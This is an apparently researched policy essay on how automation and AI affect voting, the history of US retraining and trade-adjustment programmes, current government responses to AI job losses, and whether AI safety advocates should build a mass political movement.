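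A country's politics might affect both how quickly its firms buy robots and how its people vote. The three researchers therefore used the pace of robot adoption in other countries to predict the pace at home, as they explain in an earlier version of the paper, *We Were The Robots* (2019). The link also held when they accounted for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism, fears about status and exposure to globalisation.

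Robots could change how these people voted even if they didn't blame robots for their problems. People more exposed to robots were less likely to have a permanent contract, thought worse of their economic situation, and were less satisfied with government and democracy. That discontent could help any party that attacks the establishment, including the radical right.

*The "Losers of Automation"* (Im, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) found that automation risk was associated with radical-right voting among people who said they were just coping on their income. These people still had something to lose, so a party that promised to protect it may have appealed to them more than to the poorest workers.

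### Do office workers react differently?

Industrial robots mainly threatened factory workers, but generative AI can do much of the work people do in offices. Knotz analysed a survey of about 23,400 people in 27 countries who were in the labour force or meant to join it. Around a third thought a robot or software would probably replace them within five years, and people with and without higher education were about equally worried. Among people with higher education, those who felt replaceable were about 3 percentage points more likely to support the populist right. They were also about 2 points less likely to support the left, though this difference could be due to chance. Among people without higher education, those who felt replaceable were not significantly more or less likely to support the populist right.

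So office workers may be at least as likely as factory workers to turn to the populist right when they feel threatened by automation. But higher education is only a rough stand-in for office work, and the survey took place just before ChatGPT came out. The result is compatible with the robot study, because Knotz asked people whether they felt at risk, while Anelli and colleagues estimated the risk. A factory worker can change his vote because his town is declining, even if he doesn't expect a robot to take his job.

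Money alone may not calm white-collar or blue-collar workers. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. One worker in five would refuse to leave their job even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary, with similar shares among white-collar (21%) and blue-collar (17%) workers. People who worked mainly for the money supported redistribution most. Among those who valued their job for its purpose, status or company, expecting AI to harm their industry was more strongly linked to political pessimism, and these workers were more inclined to call the system "rigged". The findings may help explain why displaced workers in countries with generous benefits still turn to anti-establishment parties, but they are correlations, and Jacobs works at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey.

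AI can also win votes for the party in power when it brings jobs. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) compared American counties in the presidential elections of 2020 and 2024. A typical increase in demand for AI workers, relative to the number of unemployed people, raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 percentage points. Part of the gain came from moderates who were pleased with the economy, and part from educated workers moving in. The Democrats held the presidency at the time, so voters may have been rewarding the party in power rather than moving left. The study measures hiring of people with AI skills, so it can't show how voters would react to layoffs.

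### Votes for parties with no policy on automation

Workers can vote for protection only if a party offers it. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Only 5,317 of them, roughly one in 285, were about AI and work. The table compares the responses politicians mentioned with the evidence on what workers threatened by automation want.

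| Response to AI at work | Share of responses mentioned in parliament | Demand among threatened workers |
|---|---|---|
| Investing in AI and encouraging its use | 55.2% | Worried workers in Spain wanted technology slowed |
| Regulating or restricting AI, including robot taxes | 21.8% | Higher in several studies |
| Training | 20.6% | Lower in the surveys Knotz reviews |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Studies disagree |

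Politicians mentioned training about nine times as often as compensation, although threatened workers seem to like training least of the remedies. Even when politicians talked about regulation, the largest topic was copyright and protection for creative work and the media.

Much like mainstream conservatives, radical-right speakers described AI as an opportunity far more often than as a threat, and they favoured investment over restriction. Only the radical left consistently did the reverse. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that the radical right is comfortable talking about national competition and the fear of falling behind, but not about workplace regulation. Their study looked mainly at lower houses, so it would have missed some American critics of AI on the right, such as Steve Bannon, who isn't in Congress, and Josh Hawley, who is in the Senate.

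Politicians have some reason to stay vague. Nobody yet knows which workers will lose most from AI, so a party can't be sure whose votes it would win. Research by Sophie Borwein and others, cited by Battiston and colleagues, also suggests that promises to protect workers win less support when the threat is automation or AI than when it is offshoring. A candidate in a declining factory town therefore does better to talk about foreign competition, which also encourages voters to keep blaming it.

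When harm from automation doesn't lead to government action, it is mostly because the affected workers don't demand a policy on automation. Economic damage can change votes even if workers never connect it to technology, but officials then learn little about what those voters want done about automation. More visible layoffs could change this, especially if they hit many people in the same occupation at once. Until then, a party that wins these votes can respond with limits on immigration and trade, which won't restore jobs lost to software.

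## What have governments done about jobs lost to technology?

Workers harmed by automation rarely demand a policy on it, but governments have sometimes introduced one anyway. In 1962 the US Congress created one programme to retrain workers displaced by machines and another to help workers who lost their jobs to imports. Politicians and organised groups designed both programmes, which struggled once those groups wanted something else. Governments have so far responded to AI mostly with studies, training courses and new questions on forms.

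### The automation scare of the 1960s

An American recession ended in February 1961, but unemployment was still 7.1% that May, according to Conversable Economist (2014). Many people blamed automation. TIME reported that Russell Ackoff, an expert on business problems, considered automation the country's second most important problem, after peace.

Kremen's *MDTA* recounts that unemployment was the chief issue in the 1958 elections, when the Democrats took 12 Senate seats and 49 House seats from the Republicans, the president's party. In 1960 John F. Kennedy spent almost a month campaigning in West Virginia, where coal towns were losing jobs to machines and to other fuels. In May 1961, as president, he asked Congress to retrain several hundred thousand workers over four years. That February, 5.4 million people had been out of work, so retraining even 500,000 would have reached less than a tenth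 of that number.

Specialists in vocational education turned voters' anger about unemployment into a retraining bill. An official from Pennsylvania's vocational programme suggested the idea to Senator Joseph Clark, then drafted the bill at the Washington headquarters of the American Vocational Association, a powerful lobby. The Kennedy administration wrote a rival version that put the Labor Department in charge. The association submitted 34 amendments to that version, and a Senate subcommittee accepted 20. Unions considered retraining a low priority and got involved mainly because they wanted the Labor Department to control it.

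Liberals in Congress supported retraining because they thought it would help people escape the misery of unemployment, and conservatives because they hoped it would get people off benefits. The House passed the Manpower Development and Training Act by 354 votes to 62, and Kennedy signed it in March 1962. Eligible workers could get up to 52 weeks of training, according to the Richmond Fed.

### The commission that reported too late

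The fear of automation outlasted the recession. In his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1964), President Lyndon Johnson asked for a national commission on it. Interest groups were demanding action but disagreed on what kind, as McGee describes in *Confronting Automation*. Congress approved the commission that August, when unemployment was about 5%. Its 14 members included Walter Reuther, the leader of the car workers' union, and Thomas Watson, the head of IBM.

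In February 1966 the commission published *Technology and the American Economy*, which blamed high unemployment on weak demand rather than on machines. Output per hour had been growing by 3.2% a year since 1947, and the commission expected the labour force to grow by about 1.9% a year. If hours per worker stay the same, the economy has to grow by roughly 5.1% a year to keep unemployment from rising. At 4% growth, the number of jobs rises by only about 0.8%, and another 1.1% of the labour force is out of work each year. According to the commission, technology helped determine which workers lost their jobs, but economic growth determined how many were unemployed and for how long.

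Even so, the commission wanted the government to employ people who couldn't find other work, guarantee every family a minimum income, and provide 14 years of free public education. It also proposed a national computer system to match workers with jobs, and a permanent program to help families who needed to leave declining areas.

By the time the report appeared, unemployment had fallen to 3.8%. The commission's chairman acknowledged that public concern had shifted to inflation, but he insisted that the problems of adjustment would stay urgent for many years. Politicians had moved on to inflation and the Vietnam War, according to *Chasing policies, chasing jobs, chasing automation* (Holmes, 2024). The government shelved the proposals, according to a history in Bunk. A few of the ideas came back for other reasons. President Nixon's plan for a minimum family income passed the House in 1970 but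 died in the Senate, and Congress funded public jobs in 1971, after unemployment had risen again. The retraining programme survived until 1973, but as jobs became plentiful, officials redirected it from displaced workers to the poor and unskilled.

This looks like Downs's issue-attention cycle, except that people had a good reason to lose interest. Most people who wanted jobs could now find them. Tax cuts, and then spending on the war, had done more for the unemployed than a retraining programme of that size could have.

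The commission may still have been too confident about the long run. In December 1966 a reviewer in The New York Review of Books imagined a commission on the employment of horses, appointed in 1907. America's horse population had long been growing, so this imagined commission would probably have predicted more growth. Then cars, lorries and tractors arrived, and no amount of government spending could have saved the horses' jobs. The reviewer thought people would do better because they can vote for a share of what the machines produce, but that assumes voters will know what to ask for.

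### Paying workers for losses from trade

Trade is the closest test of whether governments compensate people who lose from economic change because, like automation, it can make a country richer while putting particular people out of work. In 1954 David McDonald, the president of the steelworkers' union, proposed helping those workers, but the presidential commission he sat on rejected the idea by 16 votes to 1. Kennedy revived it because he wanted to cut tariffs and needed union support, as Aho and Bayard explain in *Costs and Benefits of Trade Adjustment Assistance* (1984). Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in the Trade Expansion Act of 1962.

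The US Trade Adjustment Assistance program, created for workers who lost their jobs to imports, helped nobody for more than six years. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, reports that officials rejected the first 26 applications because Congress had written strict rules and the tariff commission interpreted them even more strictly. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and nearly 700,000 workers qualified in 1980. President Reagan's administration then cut the approval rate from 81% to below 15%.

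Laid-off workers could get help only after a group of them, their union, their employer or a state agency petitioned the Labor Department. Investigators then decided whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the job losses. Approved workers could get training and up to 130 weeks of income support, counting ordinary unemployment benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2023). Workers aged 50 or over who took a worse-paid job could instead get wage insurance, which covered half the difference in pay for two years, up to $10,000 in total. Someone who went from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 one would receive $5,000 a year.

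Most people who lost their jobs to trade received nothing. Economists estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

### Did the help work?

The official evaluation, *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012), compared TAA participants with similar unemployed workers who weren't eligible. Participants earned less at first, partly because they were in training. In the fourth year, they earned somewhere between about the same as the comparison group and $3,300 less. Only 37% of trainees in TAA-funded courses found work in the field they had trained for. The evaluation estimated the net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant.

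But many participants finished training during the worst recession in decades, while most of the comparison group had gone back to work before the recession began. Four years may also be too short a period to judge training that can last two years.

In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, the economist Benjamin Hyman avoided some of these problems by comparing workers whose petitions went to different Labor Department investigators. Some investigators approved far more petitions than others, and the assignments were close to random. Suppose lenient investigators approve 80% of petitions and strict ones approve 60%, and workers who get a lenient investigator later earn $2,000 more on average. That difference comes from the 20% who qualified only because of their investigator, so those workers gained about $10,000 each on average. Hyman estimated that workers who retrained earned about $50,000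 more over ten years, after giving up roughly $10,000 in income during the training. The gains faded in states where training was short.

Hyman and two colleagues also studied wage insurance by comparing workers just above and just below the minimum age of 50. The insurance raised employment for two years and earnings by $18,000 over four years, and the government got back more than it spent. These results are more convincing than the official evaluation of TAA, because TAA participants may have differed from other unemployed workers in ways that the evaluation's matching couldn't capture. TAA's worst failure was probably that it reached too few workers.

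### Did compensation win votes?

Voters seem to notice this kind of help. In *Costly Jobs*, Margalit (2011) used records of petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to measure trade-related layoffs across American counties. Voters turned against the president more after layoffs caused by foreign competition than after other layoffs. Between 2000 and 2004, this loss of support was smaller in areas where the government had approved help for more of the affected workers.

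Trade-related layoffs reduced President Bush's national vote share by only about 0.2 percentage points in 2004, according to Good Authority. The government didn't approve petitions at random, though Margalit checked that it hadn't simply rejected more of them in Democratic areas. Leibenluft cites two later studies that point in the same direction, finding that counties with more successful petitions asked for less protection from imports and gave Donald Trump a slightly lower share of the vote in 2016.

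In *How Legislators Respond to Localized Economic Shocks*, James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall (2015) compared the votes of US House members whose districts faced different levels of competition from Chinese imports. Members from harder-hit districts became more protectionist on trade bills but didn't vote differently on anything else. The change was largest among members most at risk of losing their seats. Import competition didn't make incumbents more likely to lose, and Feigenbaum and Hall suggest that members protected themselves by changing their votes on trade.

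That is good evidence that damage to a district can change how its representative votes. But members responded by opposing the cause of the job losses, and did not generally shift towards helping the people who had lost their jobs. A representative whose constituents lose office jobs to software has few chances to vote against the cause, and opposing a data centre may be the closest substitute.

### Why Congress let the programme lapse

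TAA stopped accepting new workers on July 1, 2022, because its 2015 authorisation had run out. The House had passed two bills that would have extended it, but the Senate didn't agree. The U.S. Department of Labor said the lapse would affect nearly 100,000 workers a year. According to HuffPost, the best remaining chance for an extension had been a bill to subsidise computer chip factories, but that bill moved forward without one. The steelworkers' president still supported the bill because it would create jobs.

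Critics had a reasonable argument for letting Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) lapse. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cited the official evaluation to argue that the program was costly and ineffective. But experts had been calling TAA a failure since 1971, and Congress had kept renewing it anyway.

Supporters of free trade no longer needed Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to win union support for a trade deal. Congress had usually renewed TAA together with the president's power to negotiate trade agreements. That power expired in July 2021, and by July 2023 the Biden administration hadn't asked Congress to renew it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Firms* (2023). Unions had always been lukewarm about the programme. Since the 1970s they had called it "burial insurance" because it paid workers after their jobs had gone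 instead of saving the jobs. In late 2024 WITA (2024), a trade association, called the programme's prospects "decisively dim".

### What governments are doing about AI

Several governments have started by trying to count the people who lose jobs to AI, since they can't easily compensate those people without knowing who they are. Since March 2025, New York has required employers that file notice of a mass layoff to state on the form whether automation or AI was a reason. No company ticked the box in the first few months. Employers have little reason to tick it, since doing so could bring bad publicity and officials can't easily disprove a denial.

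A layoff form also misses people who are never hired, and the damage from AI seems clearest so far among young people looking for work. During the first automation scare, Walter Buckingham, who ran a school of industrial management, told Congress that the displaced worker isn't fired: "He is the one who is not hired." In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, tried to address this with a bill that would make large companies and federal agencies tell the Labor Department how many people they had laid off, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled, because of AI. But managers who cancelled ten vacancies when sales were weak and they had just bought new software may not know how many to attribute to AI.

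The American and British governments have set out to study the problem themselves. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the Labor Department to create an AI Workforce Research Hub. Britain announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit in January 2026, and nine months later the chancellor promised £10 million a year for research on the subject.

Training is the most popular kind of practical help. Britain wants to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030, which may help people keep up with changes in their jobs but is different from retraining people who have lost theirs. Singapore goes further, and since April 2025 has offered people who lose a low- or middle-income job up to S$6,000 over six months while they look for work. Singaporeans aged 40 and over can also get up to S$3,000 a month during long full-time courses. Neither benefit requires proof that technology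 caused the job loss, so Singapore avoids the investigations that slowed TAA.

Few governments have tried taxing automation. The argument for a tax is that employers pay payroll taxes on workers but not on software. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and software that can do her job costs $52,000. Without taxes, the company would keep her. A payroll tax of 7.65% brings her cost to $53,825, so the company buys the software, even though it costs more than she does before tax. A tax on automation could correct this, but officials would have to decide which software replaces workers and which helps them, and the same software often does both. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a "robot tax" in October 2025. South Korea has come closest to having one, by cutting a tax break for automation equipment starting in 2018, well before generative AI.

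| Government | Measure | Type |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Question about automation on mass-layoff notices, since March 2025 | New rule under an existing law |
| United States | Company reports on AI layoffs and unfilled jobs (Warner and Hawley), November 2025 | Proposal |
| United States | AI Workforce Research Hub, announced July 2025 | Study |
| United States | Tax on automation (Sanders), October 2025 | Proposal |
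| Britain | AI skills for 10 million workers by 2030 | Programme |
| Britain | AI and the Future of Work Unit, and £10 million a year for research | Study |
| Singapore | Payments and training allowances for people who need new work | Programme |
| South Korea | Smaller tax break for automation equipment, since 2018 | Law |

None of these measures pays workers specifically because they lost their jobs to AI. The measures are also small compared with public concern. Eight in ten American adults want government to make protecting workers a priority. Britain's new research funding comes to about 30p a year per worker.

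### Why so little?

Uncertainty about how many jobs AI will destroy explains part of the delay. But Congress passed both of its 1962 programmes without knowing how many workers automation or trade would displace. Politicians can promise help despite this uncertainty, though it makes it easier for them to promise inexpensive programmes.

Cost becomes a bigger obstacle if many workers are harmed. Paying $10,000 each to a million workers would cost $10 billion, about 20 times what Congress provided for Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2023. Wage insurance may eventually pay for itself, but a government has to fund it up front.

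Governments probably choose training so often because people disagree about other remedies. Almost nobody objects to training, as Kennedy's allies found in 1962, whereas a minimum income or a tax on software would provoke opposition. This may also be why politicians talk about training far more than about compensation.

Business opposition has mattered less so far. Business groups and conservatives did resist a larger TAA, which they thought was wasteful and feared would lead to a bigger welfare state. Companies would presumably resist a serious tax on automation too, but no such tax has come close to passing in the United States, and reporting rules and training courses cost companies little.

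The weak organisation of displaced workers explains more than any of these. Leibenluft points out that people who have just lost their jobs are badly placed to organise politically. TAA's lapse affected 100,000 workers a year, or about 230 per congressional district if spread evenly, and most of them wouldn't have known one another. Unions fight hardest for members who still have jobs, and graduates who can't get a first job usually have no union. With so little pressure from the people it was meant to help, TAA could go for years without helping anyone, and later lapse, with few consequences for the politicians responsible.

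### The case for waiting

Governments may be right not to hurry. In the 1960s unemployment fell from 7.1% to 3.8% while politicians argued about automation, and the country managed without the commission's boldest proposals. Governments could also train people for the wrong work. Only about a third of TAA's trainees found jobs in the fields they had studied, and AI makes it even harder to predict which skills employers will want in five years. Ordinary unemployment benefits already help some people who lose their jobs, whatever the cause.

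But a government that waits for clear evidence may then need years to build a programme. After Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993, officials took more than three years to start paying out a small fund for the towns that the agreement harmed. The largest expansion of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) since the 1970s came in 2009, after much of the damage from Chinese imports had happened.

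Legislators could avoid some of this delay, without predicting what AI will do, by passing a law now that makes unemployment benefits larger and longer-lasting once unemployment passes a certain level. Such a law would cost little if the fears turn out to be wrong. The Century Foundation, a think tank, has proposed extending TAA to people who lose their jobs to technology, using an official list of affected occupations. Leibenluft would rather raise support for all displaced workers and give extra help to people displaced by AI only where they face unusual difficulties. Otherwise, a well-paid analyst who lost her job to AI could get more help than a cleaner whose employer went bankrupt. A general programme would cover more people, which would make it more expensive but also give more people a reason to defend it.

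## Should advocates try to make AI a mass political issue?

Programmes for displaced workers were easy to neglect because the workers weren't organised. People who worry about catastrophic AI risk aren't organised either, and they disagree about what to do. Some want to build a popular movement that politicians would be afraid to ignore. Others expect public attention to produce bad laws and would rather negotiate quietly. The head of a French think tank wants to start by convincing perhaps a thousand influential people.

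### The case for keeping AI out of the spotlight

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *Seductive Salience* (2026) that once voters care a lot about AI, AI policy will depend mainly on factors other than AI. He expects people who fear losing their jobs to AI to blame it for unemployment of every kind, and politicians to connect it to whatever they already campaign on. Bernie Sanders has spent decades attacking corporate power, so Leicht thinks he would have turned against AI companies even if safety campaigners had never spoken to him. Support for AI rules would then rise and fall with the economy, and politicians would choose rules that respond to voters' grievances rather than to the risks from AI.

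This matters most where a clumsy rule could be worse than none. Leicht considers frontier AI safety such a case, because heavy-handed rules might lead companies to use their best models only internally, where the public has less influence over them.

He makes an exception for large-scale redistribution to workers, which he thinks could never pass without public backing. He also accepts that public attention can help block a policy, as it did with the moratorium on state AI laws, but he doesn't think it helps design one. He points out that the coalition against the moratorium has since split over what to ask for next.

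Leicht had already argued against a popular movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025). Experts keep changing their minds about which AI rules would help, but people who join a movement for a particular demand may see any change as a betrayal. A campaign to pause AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would already have been out of date. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could judge their success by the number of deaths. Nobody can count the AI catastrophes that didn't happen, so members' other grievances could easily take over the movement.

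Leicht also worries that a movement would make genuine concern look fake. A politician who courts 5,000 activists hopes that they reflect the mood of many more voters. Activists recruited with donors' money are weaker evidence of that mood, and opponents can use them to dismiss everyone else's worries as manufactured too. He would rather have narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as the youth organisation Encode.

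Leicht's argument about fake support looks weaker than his others. He credits the moratorium's defeat to opposition that seemed genuine, but Steve Bannon and Mike Davis had organised many of the calls to senators. Funded campaign groups were also much more visible in 2026, yet Congress took AI more seriously that year. His warning about other grievances has held up better. Voters' anger at data centres has produced rules on electricity and water, but none on how companies test their models.

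### The case for a popular movement

Supporters of a mass movement argue that companies will always win in private. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* (2026), an essay by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, says AI companies and their allies had over 530 ministerial-level meetings in Britain and outnumbered every other voice by 8.7 to 1. Like Culpepper, the founder thinks business does best when the public pays little attention.

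Leicht replies that safety groups have rich donors and good contacts in Washington, so this isn't a fight between "scrappy NGOs" and the tobacco industry. He is right about the money. In the New York primary that Alex Bores lost, the network supporting AI safeguards spent nearly twice as much as the industry's. But ministers give access to companies whose investment they want, and donors can't easily buy that access.

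Private persuasion can also produce weak results. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) lists President Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act among the successes of working behind the scenes, but Trump revoked the order and the EU moved to weaken and delay the Act. Few voters would have noticed either change. In the essay discussed above, the founder hopes public concern about a narrower harm can protect a wider law. In Britain, anger over the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful content on Instagram, helped lead to the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than that danger. The founder admits that the overlap between laws of this kind and frontier AI safety is the least proven part of the argument.

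Officials also need a political reason to act. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a new campaign group, said that Congress will deal with AI one way or another and that organised groups will shape the result. He warned that if AI safety advocates stay out of politics, their "concerns will be left out" (Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, 2026). PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, welcomes people with any worry about AI if they agree with its proposed solutions. Its organising director, Felix De Simone, wants to keep the cause bipartisan because he saw climate change become a partisan issue.

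AI protests have drawn few people so far. One in San Francisco in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most, and about 300 joined PauseAI's largest protest, in London that February. The founder's essay contrasts the London march with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected over 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair, because signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, but it is consistent with polls on which AI issues people care about.

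Movements can also be slow. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which defeated powerful economic interests. Campaigners founded a committee in 1787, Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and ending slavery itself took about three more decades. If dangerous AI arrives within five years, a movement would have to succeed much faster.

### Would it be enough to convince a thousand people?

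Most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French AI safety think tank CeSIA. The essay counts advisers, officials and leading journalists as well as ministers, because they draft, enforce and explain laws. It argues that governments already know of useful measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, but don't require them because too few of these people believe in the danger. Disbelief could also weaken enforcement of the EU's AI Act, so companies might break it without a meaningful penalty.

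CeSIA's head declares an interest, since the think tank does the kind of work the essay recommends that donors fund, and tells readers to "discount accordingly". Two years of meetings with officials are still useful evidence, but they are one person's experience, and the claim about 100 to 1,000 policymakers is an estimate, not a survey result.

The essay's other figures support parts of the argument:

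| Figure in the essay | What it can't show |
|---|---|
| Of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society | Whether more meetings would have changed the Commission's policy |
| US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate | Whether one more advocate would achieve more than one more researcher |
| One of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation used the word "takeover" | What senior policymakers believe |
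| 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026 | How many would vote for a law |

The UN figure came from a search for exact words, which misses people who describe the same fear differently. A reader used an AI model to check the submissions and found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control. CeSIA's head accepted that the search for "takeover" was too narrow, but replied that only about nine submissions described a threat to humanity's survival or its control over its own future. That is still under 1%, so the subject was rare in the consultation, though less rare than the original figure suggested.

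The number of members of Congress in the count had been doubling roughly every five and a half months. That pace can't last long, since the count would reach all 535 members within two years. But it suggests that American politicians were already learning quickly about the danger from AI.

Belief doesn't guarantee action, either. Andy Burnham has called AI's progress dangerous, but Britain still has no law on frontier models. Mike Johnson heard the warnings in September and rejected them. CeSIA's head accepts that belief and public pressure both matter, and doesn't rank them. The essay's best example of private persuasion comes from Canada, where one ControlAI employee got MPs from several parties to sign a statement, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. That is an impressive result for one person, though holding hearings is not the same as passing a law.

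### Which messages make people act?

If advocates do want a movement, they probably shouldn't lead with extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and found that 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. It also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, they saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

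This method ranks messages but doesn't show whether any of them works. Six messages that would each persuade 30% to 35% of people to write to a legislator would still be ranked from first to last. The researchers also set out to find ways of mobilising the public, so they weren't neutral about whether it should be done. One of their findings complicates the case for talking about jobs. People in their focus groups cared deeply about work but rarely connected it to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

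A British experiment by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. It randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* reports that environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, jobs scored 58 and extinction scored 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Extinction also came last in the American test, but jobs came first, perhaps because that test didn't include environmental messages.

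The AI issues that worry people most may not be the ones they are most willing to act on. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that Social Change Lab found that people were most concerned about AI-enabled warfare, and infers that warfare is the most likely cause of protests. But environmental harm ranked highest on the index of willingness to act. According to an essay by Social Change Lab's founder, anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

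Some claims that warnings about extinction have backfired go too far. The founder's essay says the Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and Scala, who work for Seismic, cite its survey among polls showing that concern was steady at around 60%. These figures may come from different questions, so they are poor evidence of a backfire.

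Warnings about extinction don't seem to distract people from other problems. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Hoes and Gilardi found that such warnings raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that institutions could still be distracted, since funding and regulators' attention are limited. The experiments also don't show whether people who join a campaign over jobs or children will later support rules for frontier AI. A broad movement would need many of its members to do both.

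Campaigners should also be wary of assuming that the most alarming message will win the most support. When Battiston and colleagues offered people in three countries a choice of petitions on AI and automation, 52% of those who signed chose the balanced one and 36% the pessimistic one. Reading a politician's statement also tended to weaken people's existing views rather than harden them. This slightly eases the concern that public debate would divide voters, but the politician was fictitious, and real party leaders would probably be more divisive.

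### Do radical groups help or hurt moderate ones?

Radical protesters can make moderate campaigners look reasonable or make the whole cause look bad. Leicht accepts that moderates often benefit, provided the public sees them as clearly separate from the radicals. He doubts that AI safety groups could stay separate, because they are few and share donors.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the effect can be positive or negative, and that violence is especially likely to do damage. She gave the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the protests, and the group said it had failed. But Social Change Lab credits it with making insulation a much more prominent issue, and moderate groups then won changes in policy. Energy prices also soared soon after the protests, which gave ministers a separate reason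 to care about insulation.

In a randomised trial, people who read an article about disruptive climate protests in Britain were more likely to name the environment as one of the country's top problems, according to *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*. Support for three environmental policies rose by 3%, from a baseline of 47%, but the share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5%, from 54%. The article had no measurable effect on concern about climate change or on what people intended to do.

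In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argued that a broader movement might prevent violence by giving angry people something useful to do, but Leicht's reasoning suggests that every safety group would share the blame for any violence. Five months later, dozens of members of Congress were demanding action on AI, so any damage the attack did to the cause didn't deter them.

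The message tests and the climate trial measured attitudes, intentions or signatures, and none tracked whether a campaign led to a law. Insulate Britain is the only case here in which policy changed afterward, but too much else was happening to tell how much the protests contributed.

### Is it undemocratic to keep an issue quiet?

An obvious objection to settling AI rules in private is that a catastrophe could kill people who never had a say in the risk. The founder's essay says, "Decisions that bind everyone must be made with everyone in the room."

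Leicht says this concern keeps him up at night. He answers that voters elect representatives to work on difficult problems and can judge their work afterwards. He wants to give officials until at least the next presidential election to produce results, and he expects the public to have its say whatever advocates do.

That fairly describes how governments make most laws, since few voters follow them closely. But Leicht also suggests that advocates and companies could coordinate their political spending to keep politicians from raising certain AI issues. That would make it hard for voters to judge politicians' records on those issues, and voting politicians out after a catastrophe wouldn't reverse it.

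### Facts, values and the policy people want

Part of the dispute is about facts that researchers could investigate. They could track people for a year after they join a campaign about jobs or children, to see whether they come to support frontier AI rules. They could also compare how well companies obey AI laws that passed amid public attention and AI laws that passed quietly. Studies can't settle how long officials should work without public scrutiny, because that is a question of values.

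Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what each side wants. "Pause AI" is short enough for a placard, and the demand needn't change every time companies alter how they train models. Leicht's objection about technical demands is therefore much stronger against a movement for precise safety rules than against one for a pause. He opposes a popular movement for a pause partly because he thinks it would fail, but he also thinks the pause proposal from Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is bad policy. Someone who wants a pause can accept everything he says about how politicians behave and still want them to hear from angry voters.

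People's views on a pause depend in turn on how dangerous they think AI is. If a crude pause would cut the risk of catastrophe by a fifth, it would take 10 percentage points off a 50% risk but only 0.2 points off a 1% risk, at the same economic cost. CeSIA's head says that a disagreement with the policy writer Dean Ball, who prefers light regulation, is mainly about how likely catastrophe is.

Leicht and CeSIA's head do agree that advocates should prepare before public attention arrives. Leicht wants them to give politicians workable ideas on job losses now, such as a higher corporate income tax instead of a narrow tax on AI. CeSIA's head wants relationships and analysis in place before the next crisis, and admits that CeSIA was too slow when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed governments in 2026. Officials worried about cyberattacks, but most never asked whether people could lose control of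 AI.
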